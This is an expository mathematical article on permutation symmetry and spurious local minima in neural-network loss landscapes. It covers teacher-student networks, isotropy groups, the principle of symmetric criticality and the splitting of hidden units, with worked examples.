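# Permutation symmetry and spurious local minima in neural-network loss landscapes

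## Networks, loss landscapes and permutation symmetry

Permutation symmetry means that reordering the units in a hidden layer of a neural network, along with their connections, leaves the output unchanged for every input. Many different settings of the weights therefore compute the same function and have the same loss, which measures the network's error. Training lowers the loss in small steps and can stop at a spurious local minimum, where no small step lowers the loss further although better weights exist elsewhere. The link between permutation symmetry and spurious minima is clearest in small networks, where the symmetry is exact and researchers have located many of these minima.

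### The loss and its critical points

The simplest network with this symmetry has one hidden layer. It takes an input vector x with d coordinates and returns

f(x) = a₁φ(w₁·x) + a₂φ(w₂·x) + … + a_kφ(w_k·x).

Each of the k terms is a hidden unit. Unit i has a vector wᵢ of d incoming weights and a single outgoing weight aᵢ. It takes the inner product of wᵢ with the input, applies the activation function φ, and multiplies the result by aᵢ. In this literature, φ is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), φ(z) = max(0, z). The vectors wᵢ are the rows of a k × d weight matrix W. Networks in practice often add a constant, the bias, inside φ, but most of the theory leaves it out.

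Suppose the inputs x come from a probability distribution and each has a target value y. The squared loss is L = ½E[(f(x) − y)²], where E is the average over inputs. The loss landscape is the graph of L as a function of the weights. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which L falls fastest. As the step size approaches zero, this becomes a continuous motion called gradient flow.

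A critical point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient of L is zero, so gradient descent does not move from it. It is a local minimum if no nearby setting has lower loss, and a saddle if the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is usually enough to tell them apart. Its eigenvalues give the curvature at the point. If all are positive, the point is a local minimum, and if some are positive and some negative, it is a saddle. If some are zero, the Hessian may not be enough to classify the point.

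A function of two variables from Arjevani (2024), in *Symmetry & Critical Points*, shows all of this at once:

h(x, y) = x⁴ + x²y² + y⁴ − 2x² − 2y².

The function h has nine critical points. At the origin both Hessian eigenvalues are −4, so the origin is a maximum. At (1, 0) they are 8 and −2, so this point is a saddle, with h = −1. At x = y = √(2/3) they are 8 and 8/3, so this point is a minimum, with h = −4/3. (The paper prints this coordinate as √(3/2), but the gradient vanishes at √(2/3).) The other six points are mirror images of the last two, because h does not change when x and y are swapped or when either changes sign. All four minima are equally deep, so none is spurious.

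A network with a single ReLU unit can have a spurious minimum. Let x be a single number with a standard normal distribution, let the target be φ(x), and let the network be aφ(wx). When w is negative, the network is active only where x < 0 and the target only where x > 0, so the loss is ¼(a²w² + 1). At a = 0, w = −1 the loss is ¼, and no small change to a or w lowers it, but a = w = 1 gives zero loss. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) contains this example in a slightly different parametrization. With one unit and one input there is nothing to permute, so permutation symmetry cannot be the only source of spurious minima.

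### Teacher and student

When a network trained on real data ends with a high loss, it is hard to tell whether descent stopped at a bad minimum or the network is too small to represent the target. The teacher–student setting removes the second possibility. A fixed network, the teacher, labels the inputs, and training adjusts a second network, the student, to reproduce those labels. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, call the problem well-specified when the two networks have equally many hidden units and overparameterized when the student has more. (Practitioners normally use "overparameterized" to compare the number of weights with the number of training examples.) In both cases the student is large enough to reach zero loss by copying the teacher's weights, so any local minimum with positive loss is spurious.

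In *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) analysed a student with two ReLU units learning from a teacher with two, so the student had exactly as many units as it needed. They assumed unlimited Gaussian data, no biases, and student outgoing weights always at their optimal values. If the teacher's two outgoing weights have the same sign, every local minimum is global. If the signs differ, there are also spurious minima in which both student units align with the same teacher unit and leave the other teacher unit unmatched.

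Statistical physicists have used the teacher-student setting since the 1980s, according to *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Arjevani and Field, 2021). The setting is artificial, since no small network labels real data, and the choice of teacher matters a good deal, as the two-unit case shows. Much of the theory of symmetry concerns one teacher with d units, whose weight matrix V is the d × d identity and whose outgoing weights are all one. This teacher computes φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) + … + φ(x_d) on standard Gaussian inputs. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) still uses this task, with a student that has three layers of weights.

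### Swapping hidden units

Take a network with two hidden units and two inputs,

f(x) = 2φ(x₁ + 3x₂) + 5φ(x₁ − x₂).

The network's first hidden unit has incoming weights (1, 3) and outgoing weight 2, and its second has incoming weights (1, −1) and outgoing weight 5. Swapping the units together with all their weights gives a different point in weight space, but it only reorders the two terms of the sum, so the output stays the same. At x = (2, 1), both versions return 10 + 5 = 15. Swapping only the incoming weights would change the output to 5·5 + 2·1 = 27.

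The same holds for any activation function, provided that every unit in the layer uses the same one. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys this and other symmetries of weight space. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number leaves the output unchanged. Unlike a permutation, this is a continuous symmetry. A positive outgoing weight can therefore move inside the ReLU, since aφ(w·x) = φ(aw·x), and *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) uses this to set every outgoing weight to one without loss of generality. That leaves only the matrix W to study, and swapping two hidden units swaps two of its rows.

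A layer of n units has n! orderings, so each minimum belongs to a set of n! equivalent ones. With L hidden layers of n units each, each layer can be reordered independently, so the set has (n!)^L members. For ten units per layer, that is 3,628,800 with one hidden layer and about 13 trillion with two. In *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles*, Brea, Simsek and colleagues (2019) add the condition that a minimum has this many distinct copies only if no two units in a layer have the same parameters, because exchanging two identical units gives back the same point.

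### Reordering the inputs

Brea and colleagues keep the order of the inputs fixed in their count, as most data require. Reordering hidden units is a symmetry of the architecture and leaves the loss unchanged for any data, but reordering the input coordinates does so only under certain conditions on both the data and the teacher. Arjevani and Field (2019) derive this input symmetry in a few lines in *On the Principle of Least Symmetry Breaking in Shallow ReLU Models*. L(W, V) denotes the loss of a student W against a teacher V, with all outgoing weights equal to one.

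1. Reordering the rows of W, or the rows of V, leaves L unchanged, because each network then adds up the same terms in a different order.
2. Let P be a permutation matrix, meaning the identity with its rows reordered. Replacing W by WP and V by VP has the same effect as feeding both original networks the reordered input Px. If Px has the same distribution as x, the average error stays the same, and L(WP, VP) = L(W, V).
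3. Let the teacher be the identity, V = I. Step 1 gives L(WP, I) = L(WP, P), because P and I differ only in the order of their rows. Step 2 gives L(WP, P) = L(W, I).

So L(WP, I) = L(W, I), which means that permuting the columns of W also leaves the loss unchanged. Gaussian inputs and inputs distributed uniformly over a cube both satisfy the condition in step 2. Rotation also leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged, so for Gaussian inputs any teacher with perpendicular, unit-length weight vectors gives the same landscape as the identity teacher, in rotated coordinates.

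The loss has fewer symmetries when the teacher is less symmetric. With three inputs and the teacher diag(1, 1, 2), swapping the first two input coordinates still leaves the loss unchanged, but swapping either of them with the third does not. If the teacher's weights are chosen at random, the only remaining symmetry is generally the reordering of hidden units.

### Orbits and isotropy groups

A group of transformations contains the identity, an inverse for each of its members, and the composition of any two of them. S_m is the group of all m! permutations of m objects. A pair (π, ρ), with π in S_k and ρ in S_d, turns a k × d matrix W into P_π W P_ρᵀ, where π reorders the rows and ρ reorders the columns. These pairs form the group S_k × S_d, which has k!·d! members. The group acts on the space of k × d matrices, meaning that the identity pair leaves every matrix unchanged and applying two pairs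 in turn has the same effect as applying their composition. For the identity teacher, S_k × S_d is a symmetry group of the loss.

Three more terms recur in this subject, and 3 × 3 matrices are large enough to illustrate them. The group here is S_3 × S_3, which has 6 × 6 = 36 elements.

The orbit of a matrix is the set of matrices that the group can turn it into. The orbit of the identity matrix under row and column permutations is the set of permutation matrices, which have a single 1 in each row and column and 0s elsewhere.

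The isotropy group, or stabilizer, of a matrix consists of the transformations that leave the matrix unchanged. A pair of permutations (π, ρ) moves the 1 in row i and column i of the 3 × 3 identity matrix to row π(i) and column ρ(i), so all three 1s stay on the diagonal exactly when π = ρ. The identity's isotropy group, written ΔS_3, therefore consists of the six pairs that apply the same permutation to rows and columns.

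The fixed-point subspace of a subgroup is the set of all matrices that every member of the subgroup leaves unchanged. Applying one permutation to rows and columns at once can carry any diagonal position to any other diagonal position, and any off-diagonal position to any other off-diagonal one, but it never mixes the two kinds. A matrix that all of ΔS_3 leaves unchanged must then have the form

```
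a  b  b
b  a  b
b  b  a
```

and the fixed-point subspace has two dimensions out of nine.

By the orbit–stabilizer theorem, the size of an orbit is the size of the group divided by the size of the isotropy group. Two transformations produce the same copy exactly when they differ by a member of the isotropy group, so the group splits into batches the size of the isotropy group, one for each copy. For the identity this gives 36/6 = 6 = 3!, the number of 3 × 3 permutation matrices. Other patterns, in which different letters stand for different numbers, give other counts.

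| Rows of the matrix | Isotropy group | Its size | Copies | Dimension of the fixed-point subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a a a / a a a / a a a | S_3 × S_3 | 36 | 1 | 1 |
| a b b / b a b / b b a | ΔS_3 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| a b c / b a c / d d e | Δ(S_2 × S_1) | 2 | 18 | 5 |
| nine different entries | identity only | 1 | 36 | 9 |

In the third pattern, only the first two rows and columns can be swapped. Its analogue for d × d matrices has isotropy group Δ(S_{d−1} × S_1) and, according to Arjevani and Field's 2021 paper, d·d! copies. For d = 10, there are about 36 million copies, and the matrix has 100 entries, but the fixed-point subspace still has only five dimensions.

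Copies of a matrix do not all have the same isotropy group. For example, a permutation matrix other than the identity is unchanged by pairs (π, ρ) in which π and ρ differ by a fixed relabelling. The groups are conjugate, meaning that they become identical once the rows and columns are relabelled, and writers usually say "isotropy ΔS_d" for all of them.

### Copies of a minimum and worse minima

Every point on an orbit has the same loss and the same Hessian eigenvalues, so the minima on an orbit are either all global or all spurious. In *Symmetry & critical points for a model shallow neural network*, Arjevani and Field (2020) proved that, for the identity teacher with Gaussian inputs and k = d, the loss is zero only on the orbit of the identity. The global minima are therefore the d! permutation matrices. It does not matter which one descent reaches, because the student computes the teacher's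 function exactly at each of them.

The permutation symmetries rule out a convex landscape. A strictly convex function has at most one minimum, and if the function is invariant under a group, that minimum must be fully symmetric, because otherwise the group would map it to a second minimum. The network's loss is not convex, strictly or otherwise. The average of the six 3 × 3 permutation matrices has every entry equal to 1/3, and a student with those weights computes φ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃). At the input (1, −1, 0), this student returns 0 and the teacher returns 1. The loss is therefore positive at the average but zero at all six matrices, which is impossible for a convex function.

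This does not settle whether symmetry also plays a part in spurious minima, which lie on separate orbits with positive loss. Training does reach such minima. When Huang and colleagues ran gradient flow from 10,000 random starting points with a student as wide as its teacher, the runs often ended at one of a few discrete loss levels above zero. Arjevani and Field asked in 2019, "How symmetric are local minima, which are not global?" Fixed-point subspaces are the natural place to start looking, because a critical point of the loss restricted to such a subspace is also a critical point of the full loss. Determining whether it is a minimum or a saddle takes a separate calculation.

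## Why symmetric subspaces contain critical points

At a critical point of the restricted loss, the slope is zero in every direction inside the fixed-point subspace. For a 10 × 10 weight matrix and the group ΔS_10, the subspace has two independent directions, and the other 98 point out of it. Symmetry makes the slope zero in those 98 as well. Palais (1979) named this fact in *The Principle of Symmetric Criticality*, proved it for several classes of groups and showed that it fails for others.

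### The proof

Let W be the vector of all the weights, and let G be a group of transformations that leave the loss unchanged, so that L(gW) = L(W) for every g in G. Suppose each g is orthogonal, meaning it preserves lengths and inner products. Permutations of the weights are orthogonal because reordering a vector's coordinates does not change its length. Let H be a subgroup of G with fixed-point subspace Fix(H).

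1. Choose any direction E. For every number ε, L(gW + εgE) = L(W + εE). Differentiating at ε = 0 gives ⟨∇L(gW), gE⟩ = ⟨∇L(W), E⟩, where the angle brackets denote the inner product. Since g preserves inner products, the right-hand side equals ⟨g∇L(W), gE⟩. This holds for every E, so ∇L(gW) = g∇L(W). In other words, the gradient is equivariant: transforming the weights transforms the gradient in the same way.
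2. Let W lie in Fix(H). For every h in H, h∇L(W) = ∇L(hW) = ∇L(W). The gradient is therefore unchanged by all of H, which puts it in Fix(H) too.
3. If W is a critical point of the loss restricted to Fix(H), the gradient is perpendicular to Fix(H). A vector that lies in a subspace and is also perpendicular to it must be zero, so ∇L(W) = 0.

*Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (2026) illustrates step 1 with the loss w₁² + w₂². The gradient is (2, 4) at (1, 2) and (4, 2) at the swapped point (2, 1).

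The earlier example h(x, y) = x⁴ + x²y² + y⁴ − 2x² − 2y² has nine critical points, which can now all be found using calculations in one variable. The fixed-point subspace for changing the sign of y is the x-axis, where h = x⁴ − 2x², with critical points at x = 0 and ±1. The fixed-point subspace for swapping x and y is the line x = y, where h = 3x⁴ − 4x², with critical points at x = 0 and ±√(2/3). The other four critical points are mirror images of these.

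A fixed-point subspace often has to contain a critical point. Arjevani and Field noted in 2019 that it must whenever the set of weights with loss at most C is closed and bounded for every C, because the loss then has a lowest point on each subspace. However, this critical point can be one that is already known. The fixed-point subspace of ΔS_d contains the identity matrix, so for the identity teacher the lowest point on that subspace is a known global minimum. A spurious minimum there would have to be a further critical point, which this argument doesn't guarantee.

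### When the principle fails

Physicists relied on the principle long before Palais named it. *Symmetric Criticality in Classical Field Theory* (Torre, 2010) reports that Hermann Weyl used it in 1917 to rederive the gravitational field of a spherical body, imposing the symmetry before looking for critical points. In 1969 Stephen Hawking found cosmological models for which the same method gives the wrong equations.

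Palais's simplest counterexample has two variables. The shears (q, p) → (q + rp, p), one for each real number r, form a group, and the function f(q, p) = p is invariant under it. The points fixed by every shear form the line p = 0. Since f is constant on that line, every point on it is a critical point of f restricted to the line. But the gradient of f is (0, 1) everywhere, so f itself has no critical points. The proof fails at step 1 because shears are not orthogonal.

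For groups of linear maps, Palais showed that the principle holds for all smooth invariant functions if and only if no nonzero invariant linear function vanishes on the whole fixed-point subspace. The function p violates this condition, but every finite group satisfies it. To see why, let ℓ be an invariant linear function that vanishes on the fixed-point subspace. For any vector v, the average of the vectors gv over the group is fixed, so ℓ is zero there. Since ℓ is linear and invariant, its value at the average equals ℓ(v), so ℓ(v) is also zero. Palais also proved the principle for all compact groups and for any group that acts by isometries, such as the orthogonal maps above.

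These conditions are easy to omit when restating the result. *A Tale of Two Symmetries* (Xie and Smidt, 2025) states the principle for any group that acts smoothly and whose fixed points form a smooth surface. The shears fit that description, so the statement is too broad. The principle still holds for permutations of neurons, which is how the paper uses it, because permutation groups are finite.

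The proof also requires the loss to have a gradient, which is not guaranteed everywhere for ReLU networks. Arjevani and Field showed in 2020 that the loss averaged over Gaussian inputs is smooth except on a set of weights with zero volume. At a point in this set, such as W = 0, the gradient may not exist, and then the proof does not apply. *On the Palais principle for non-smooth functionals* (2010) extends the Palais principle to some non-smooth functions when the group is compact.

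### A search with fewer unknowns

By step 2, the gradient at a matrix in the fixed-point subspace of ΔS_d has the same two-number pattern as the matrix. The d² equations for a critical point therefore reduce to two equations in two unknowns for any d. For Δ(S_{d−1} × S_1), there are five unknowns. Arjevani and Field based their 2021 analysis of spurious minima on this reduction.

The smallest case, with the full group S_3 × S_3, has one unknown. Take three inputs, the identity teacher, and a student whose nine weights all equal the same positive number a. The student computes 3aφ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃), and for standard Gaussian inputs the loss works out to

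L ≈ 6.75a² − 5.157a + 1.227.

It is lowest at a ≈ 0.382, where L ≈ 0.242. By the principle, all nine partial derivatives of the full loss are zero at that matrix. This does not yet show whether the matrix is a minimum of the full loss.

### Gradient flow stays in the subspace

Gradient flow moves the weights with velocity −∇L(W). When W is in Fix(H), so is this velocity, so a flow that starts in the subspace never leaves it. Gradient descent also stays in the subspace for any step size, since W − η∇L(W) is a linear combination of two vectors in it. If two hidden units start with identical incoming and outgoing weights, they receive identical updates at every step, and the network trains as if it had one fewer unit.

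Arjevani and Field summarize this as "isotropy can only grow over time". Under gradient flow, isotropy increases only in the limit. Where the loss is smooth, the flow can also run backwards, so a path that starts outside a fixed-point subspace cannot enter it in finite time, although it may converge to a point there.

Training usually estimates the gradient from small batches of examples, as in stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each weight. *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* lists conditions under which both methods still commute with permutations of hidden units. The loss on each batch must be invariant, the optimizer's internal state must start at zero, and interchangeable weights must share settings such as the learning rate. Reordering hidden units meets the first condition on any batch,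 so identical units stay identical. Reordering inputs generally does not, because the input distribution as a whole has that symmetry but a finite batch rarely does. Batch noise can therefore push the weights out of the fixed-point subspace of ΔS_d even when they start inside it.

The argument also covers other orthogonal symmetries. If the activation function is odd, like tanh, flipping the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2025) shows that these flips combine with permutations into a larger orthogonal group. The fixed-point subspace of a single flip consists of the networks in which that unit's weights are all zero. If the weights start at zero, they stay at zero during training. *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*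 (2025) describes training runs of an image-recognition network that end in subspaces of this type.

### Curvature along and across the subspace

Differentiating ∇L(gW) = g∇L(W) once more gives ∇²L(gW)g = g∇²L(W), where ∇²L is the Hessian. At a point W in Fix(H), the Hessian therefore commutes with every h in H. For any u in Fix(H), we then have h(∇²L(W)u) = ∇²L(W)hu = ∇²L(W)u, so the Hessian maps Fix(H) into itself. Hence ⟨∇²L(W)u, v⟩ = 0 for every v perpendicular to Fix(H).

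The Hessian therefore splits into two blocks, one for curvature along the subspace and one for curvature across it, with no cross terms. *Bifurcation analysis in a frustrated nematic cell* (2013), a paper on liquid crystals, proves this splitting alongside the principle and remarks that the splitting does not seem to appear explicitly in the literature.

The Hessian block along the subspace is the Hessian of the restricted loss, so a search inside the subspace finds only that block's eigenvalues. If they are all positive, whether the critical point is a minimum or a saddle of the full loss depends on the block across the subspace. For example, h has curvature 8 along the x-axis and −2 across it at (1, 0), so this point is a minimum of h restricted to the x-axis but a saddle of h.

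The student with nine equal weights is also a saddle, since tilting its three rows slightly apart while keeping their average fixed lowers the loss. The output does not change for inputs where all three units are active or all three are inactive. It rises only in a thin wedge around the plane x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 0, where some units are active and others are not. In that wedge the student's output was close to zero and the teacher's is positive, so the rise brings the student closer to the teacher.

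Other symmetric critical points are minima, and whether a critical point is a minimum can depend on the size of the network. Arjevani and Field found a family with isotropy Δ(S_{d−1} × S_1) whose members are saddles at d = 3 and spurious minima at d = 10.

### A linear network with two hidden units

Consider the loss

L = ½(a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ − 1)².

A simple example is a network with two hidden units, no activation function and a single input of mean zero and variance one, trained to return its input. Swapping the units exchanges their input and output weights, (w₁, a₁) and (w₂, a₂). The fixed-point subspace consists of the points with w₁ = w₂ = w and a₁ = a₂ = a, where the loss is ½(2aw − 1)². Its partial derivatives with respect to w and a are 2a(2aw − 1) and 2w(2aw − 1). Both are zero at the global minima, where 2aw = 1 and the loss is zero, and at the origin, where a = w = 0 and the loss is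 ½.

By the principle, the origin is a critical point in all four weights. Near it, L ≈ ½ − a₁w₁ − a₂w₂, so the Hessian has eigenvalues −1, −1, 1 and 1, and the origin is a saddle. Each block of the Hessian has one eigenvalue of each sign. Raising all four weights by the same amount lowers the loss along the subspace, and raising w₁ and a₁ while lowering w₂ and a₂ by the same amount lowers it perpendicular to the subspace.

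In this case the restricted loss also has a saddle, but restricting the same loss to the fixed points of a different symmetry turns the saddle into a minimum. Replacing each pair (wᵢ, aᵢ) by (−aᵢ, −wᵢ) leaves every product aᵢwᵢ unchanged, and the fixed points of this transformation satisfy aᵢ = −wᵢ. On that subspace the loss is ½(w₁² + w₂² + 1)², which is lowest at the origin. Gradient flow that starts in this subspace converges to the origin, where the loss is ½, although nearby weights outside the subspace have lower loss.

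This network has no spurious minima, since every critical point other than the origin has zero loss. Most of its global minima are not symmetric under the swap. For instance, the loss is zero at w₁ = a₁ = 1 and w₂ = a₂ = 0, where only the first unit contributes to the output.

### A minimum that becomes a saddle

The second example has a spurious minimum, and a single number c controls the curvature across the subspace. Let s = (x + y)/√2 and t = (x − y)/√2, and define

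f(x, y) = (s² − 1)² + 0.2s + ct² + t⁴.

Swapping x and y leaves s unchanged and reverses the sign of t, so f does not change. The fixed-point subspace is the line x = y, where t = 0. On this line f = (s² − 1)² + 0.2s, and its critical points solve 4s³ − 4s + 0.2 = 0, which has three solutions. At each of them, the curvature across the line is 2c.

| Value of s | f | Curvature along the line | For c = 1 | For c = −1 |
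|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.974 | 0.197 | 7.38 | spurious minimum | saddle |
| 0.050 | 1.005 | −3.97 | saddle | maximum |
| −1.024 | −0.202 | 8.59 | global minimum | saddle |

The restricted function does not depend on c, so neither do the positions of these three points or their curvatures along the line. A search confined to x = y would therefore give the same answer for c = 1 and c = −1. But the point near s = 1 is a spurious minimum when c is positive and a saddle when c is negative. At c = 0 the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue there, but the t⁴ term still makes the point a minimum.

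*Bifurcation analysis in a frustrated nematic cell* describes the same change in a liquid crystal. At one special temperature, the crystal's symmetric configuration is stable against symmetric disturbances at any cell size, but it becomes unstable against symmetry-breaking disturbances once the cell exceeds a critical size.

For c = −1, gradient flow started exactly on the line near s = 1 converges to the saddle. A small deviation t grows roughly as e^{2τ}, where τ is time, so a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ reaches order one after about 18 units of time. The flow then settles at one of two new minima, approximately (1.19, 0.19) and (0.19, 1.19), where f ≈ −0.053. Both are spurious, because f ≈ −0.452 at the two global minima. The global minima have also moved off the line, so a search along x = y would miss all four minima.

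The principle does not limit how many critical points lie outside the symmetric subspaces. *Metric Rarity and the Emergence of Symmetry in G-Invariant Potential Surfaces* (Schneider, 2026) reports that about 94% of the 30,517 known critical points in a standard model of a 13-particle cluster have no symmetry.

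## Critical points made by duplicating hidden units

Many critical points outside the symmetric subspaces come from narrower networks. Replacing one hidden unit with two that have the same incoming weights, and whose outgoing weights sum to the original's, gives a wider network that computes the same function. If the narrower network is at a critical point, the wider one is too, even when the two units have different outgoing weights and swapping them would change the weights.

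### Splitting one unit into two

Suppose a network at a critical point has a hidden unit with incoming weights w and a nonzero outgoing weight a. We can replace this unit with two units that both have incoming weights w and have outgoing weights μa and (1 − μ)a, for any real μ. The network's output stays the same because the two new terms add up to aφ(w·x). Fukumizu and Amari (1999) proved in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* that the new point is critical for every μ.

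The proof only requires looking at each derivative. Let e = f(x) − y be the network's error on an input. For the squared loss, the derivatives for unit i are

∂L/∂aᵢ = E[e φ′₀(wᵢ·x)] with φ′₀ = φ, and ∂L/∂wᵢ = aᵢ E[e φ′(wᵢ·x) x].

The derivative of the loss with respect to a unit's outgoing weight is the average of the error e times the unit's activation φ(wᵢ·x). At the narrow network's critical point, this derivative and all the others are zero. Splitting a unit into two copies, with outgoing weights μ and 1 − μ times the original, leaves e unchanged for every input, so the derivatives for the other units stay at zero. Each copy has the same derivative with respect to its outgoing weight as the original unit, which is zero. The derivatives with respect to the copies' incoming weights are μ and 1 − μ times the original one, so they are also zero. The same argument applies to other loss functions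 if e is replaced by the derivative of the loss with respect to the output.

Varying μ therefore gives a line of critical points with equal loss. Swapping the two units turns μ into 1 − μ, so the swap fixes only the point μ = ½. The principle of symmetric criticality also shows that this point is critical, because the loss restricted to networks with two identical units is the narrow network's loss. The criticality of the other points relies on a further invariance, namely that only the sum of two units' outgoing weights affects the output when their incoming weights are the same.

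### Minima and saddles on the same line

All points on the line compute the same function, but the curvature around them differs. To see this, separate the incoming weights of the two units by a small vector δ, moving them to w + (1 − μ)δ and w − μδ. The first-order changes in the output cancel. To second order, the loss changes by

½ μ(1 − μ) δᵀAδ, where A = a E[e φ″(w·x) x xᵀ].

The matrix A depends only on the narrow network and the data. The factor μ(1 − μ) is positive when μ is between 0 and 1 and negative when μ is outside that range. Fukumizu and Amari's theorem assumes that the narrow network is at a local minimum whose Hessian has only positive eigenvalues. The outcome then depends on the eigenvalues of A.

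| Eigenvalues of A | 0 < μ < 1 | μ < 0 or μ > 1 |
|---|---|---|
| all positive | local minima | saddles |
| all negative | saddles | local minima |
| some of each sign | saddles | saddles |

In all three cases, the points μ = 0 and μ = 1 are saddles. The theorem does not cover matrices with a zero eigenvalue and no eigenvalues of opposite signs. Fukumizu and Amari assumed a single output and tanh activation, but their proof extends to many other smooth activation functions. They presented the theorem as the first formal proof that such networks can have local minima.

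A small example has one input, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the activation function φ(z) = 1 + z². The target is 3 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. A single unit returns a at x = 0 and a(1 + w²) at x = 1, so when a is positive its output cannot fall as the target does. Its best choice is a = 2 and w = 0, which returns 2 for both inputs and has loss ½. Here A is the single number 2. After splitting, the outgoing weights are 2μ and 2(1 − μ), and if they stay fixed, the loss near w₁ = w₂ = 0 is

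L ≈ ½ + μw₁² + (1 − μ)w₂².

For μ between 0 and 1, both outgoing weights are positive, so the output still cannot fall and the point is a local minimum. For μ = 1.5, the outgoing weights are 3 and −1, and moving w₂ away from zero lowers the loss. Two units can match the target exactly, with outgoing weights 5 and −2 and incoming weights 0 and 1. The minima between μ = 0 and μ = 1 are therefore spurious, and all but the one at μ = ½ lie outside the subspace fixed by the swap.

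Fukumizu and Amari used this mixture of minima and saddles to explain plateaus, long periods of training when the loss hardly changes before suddenly dropping. The segment of minima attracts nearby weights. If training uses one example at a time, the noise in the updates pushes the weights back and forth along the segment, where the loss is constant, until they reach the saddles and escape.

### Several outputs and ReLU

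The condition for a minimum is harder to meet when the network has several outputs. *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization* (Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2019) traces the difference to the vector F = E[e φ′(w·x) x]. If the two copies' incoming weights move apart by δ while an amount s of outgoing weight moves from one copy to the other, the loss gains a term proportional to s(F·δ). With one output, a critical point requires aF = 0, so F is zero and the term disappears.

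With several outputs, each output has its own vector F. At a critical point, the sum of these vectors, weighted by the unit's outgoing weights, must be zero, but the individual vectors usually are not. Changing s alone does not affect the loss, so the new term dominates when s is large compared with δ, and choosing the sign of s that makes this term negative lowers the loss. Fukumizu and colleagues proved that if at least one F is nonzero and all eigenvalues of A have the same sign, every point on the line except μ = 0 and μ = 1 is a saddle. If A has eigenvalues of both signs, these points are saddles whatever the value of F.

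ReLU has no curvature except at its kink, so A is zero on a finite training set unless some example lies exactly on the kink. The same paper showed that splitting a ReLU unit still produces a saddle if F is not zero. With a single output, F is zero and a minimum stays a minimum. Near the split point, the two copies are active on the same training examples as the original unit, so small changes to them can only produce outputs that small changes to the original could also produce. When the loss is instead an average over Gaussian inputs, some inputs always lie near the kink, and extra units can turn spurious minima into saddles.

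Adding a ReLU unit with a bias that keeps it inactive on every training example also leaves the outputs on the training set unchanged. Fukumizu and colleagues proved that adding such a unit always turns a minimum of the narrow network into a minimum of the wide one, because small changes to an inactive unit don't affect those outputs. A spurious minimum of a small ReLU network can therefore persist in a much larger one. For tanh networks, the closest equivalent is a unit with constant output and zero outgoing weight, and Fukumizu and Amari showed that adding one always gives a saddle.

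### Narrow networks inside wide and deep ones

Splitting also works inside deeper networks, since the layers after the split receive the same signals as before. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) stated the general principle in *Embedding Principle of Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* that the loss landscape of a deep network contains all the critical points of all narrower networks, with the same output functions. This holds for any training data if the loss and activation functions are differentiable. *Embedding Principle in Depth for the Loss Landscape Analysis* (2022) established a similar relation between networks of different depths.

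Duplicating hidden units turns every critical point of the narrow network into critical points of the wide one, but those that come from a spurious minimum may all be saddles. A saddle with a direction of negative curvature cannot become a minimum, because the wide network can reproduce the narrow network's move in that direction, which lowers the loss.

### Paths between equivalent minima

Duplicated units also occur on paths between reordered copies of a global minimum. Brea and colleagues constructed such paths as follows.

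1. Start at a global minimum and choose two units in the same layer.
2. Reduce the distance between their incoming weight vectors by a small step. Hold the distance fixed and run gradient descent on everything else until it converges. Repeat until the distance is zero.
3. Shift outgoing weight from one unit to the other until their outgoing weights are equal. The loss stays constant during this step.
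4. The units are now identical, so exchanging their labels changes nothing. Retrace the path with the labels exchanged, which leads to a copy of the original minimum with the two units swapped.

The point reached in step 3 is a *permutation point*, the point μ = ½ on a line obtained by splitting a unit of a network with one unit fewer. From there, the whole layer can be reordered without changing the loss. Moving all the outgoing weight to one of the two copies leaves the other with no effect on the output, so its incoming weights can change freely until they match those of a third unit. It can then take over the third unit's outgoing weight, which leaves the third unit's incoming weights free to change, and so on.

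Two of the paper's statements are too strong. Brea and colleagues say that permutation points have at most one direction of negative curvature, but for a single output the expansion above gives one for each negative eigenvalue of A. They also say that every way of dividing the outgoing weights between the two units gives a critical point. With several outputs, this is guaranteed only if both units' outgoing weight vectors are multiples of the original one, a restriction that Fukumizu and colleagues include in their theorem. The paths do not depend on either statement.

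Brea and colleagues first tested the method on a network with two inputs, five ReLU units and one output. Merging units 1 and 3 led to the same configuration as merging units 3 and 4, while merging units 2 and 5 led to a higher loss. The barrier height between two equivalent minima therefore depends on which units the path merges.

They then used networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The networks had two hidden layers of 10, 15, 20 or 25 units each. They merged two units in the second hidden layer that had similar incoming weights. In most runs the loss rose steadily up to the permutation point, which indicates that this point is a saddle. In a few, the path crossed a saddle earlier. The barrier was lower in wider networks, and accuracy on the training images fell only slightly along the path.

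### One extra unit joins the global minima

The loss must rise along these paths because the network has no spare unit. With one more unit than the task requires, the same moves are possible at zero loss. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) uses this to prove that one extra unit per hidden layer joins all the reordered copies of a global minimum into a single connected set.

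The simplest case is a student with two units and a teacher with one. Suppose the student's first unit has the teacher's weights, w and a, and its second has incoming weights w′ and outgoing weight zero. Three straight moves exchange the two units:

1. Move the second unit's incoming weights from w′ to w.
2. Shift the outgoing weight a from the first unit to the second.
3. Move the first unit's incoming weights from w to w′.

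The student computes the teacher's function throughout. In a wider network, repeating these moves produces any reordering.

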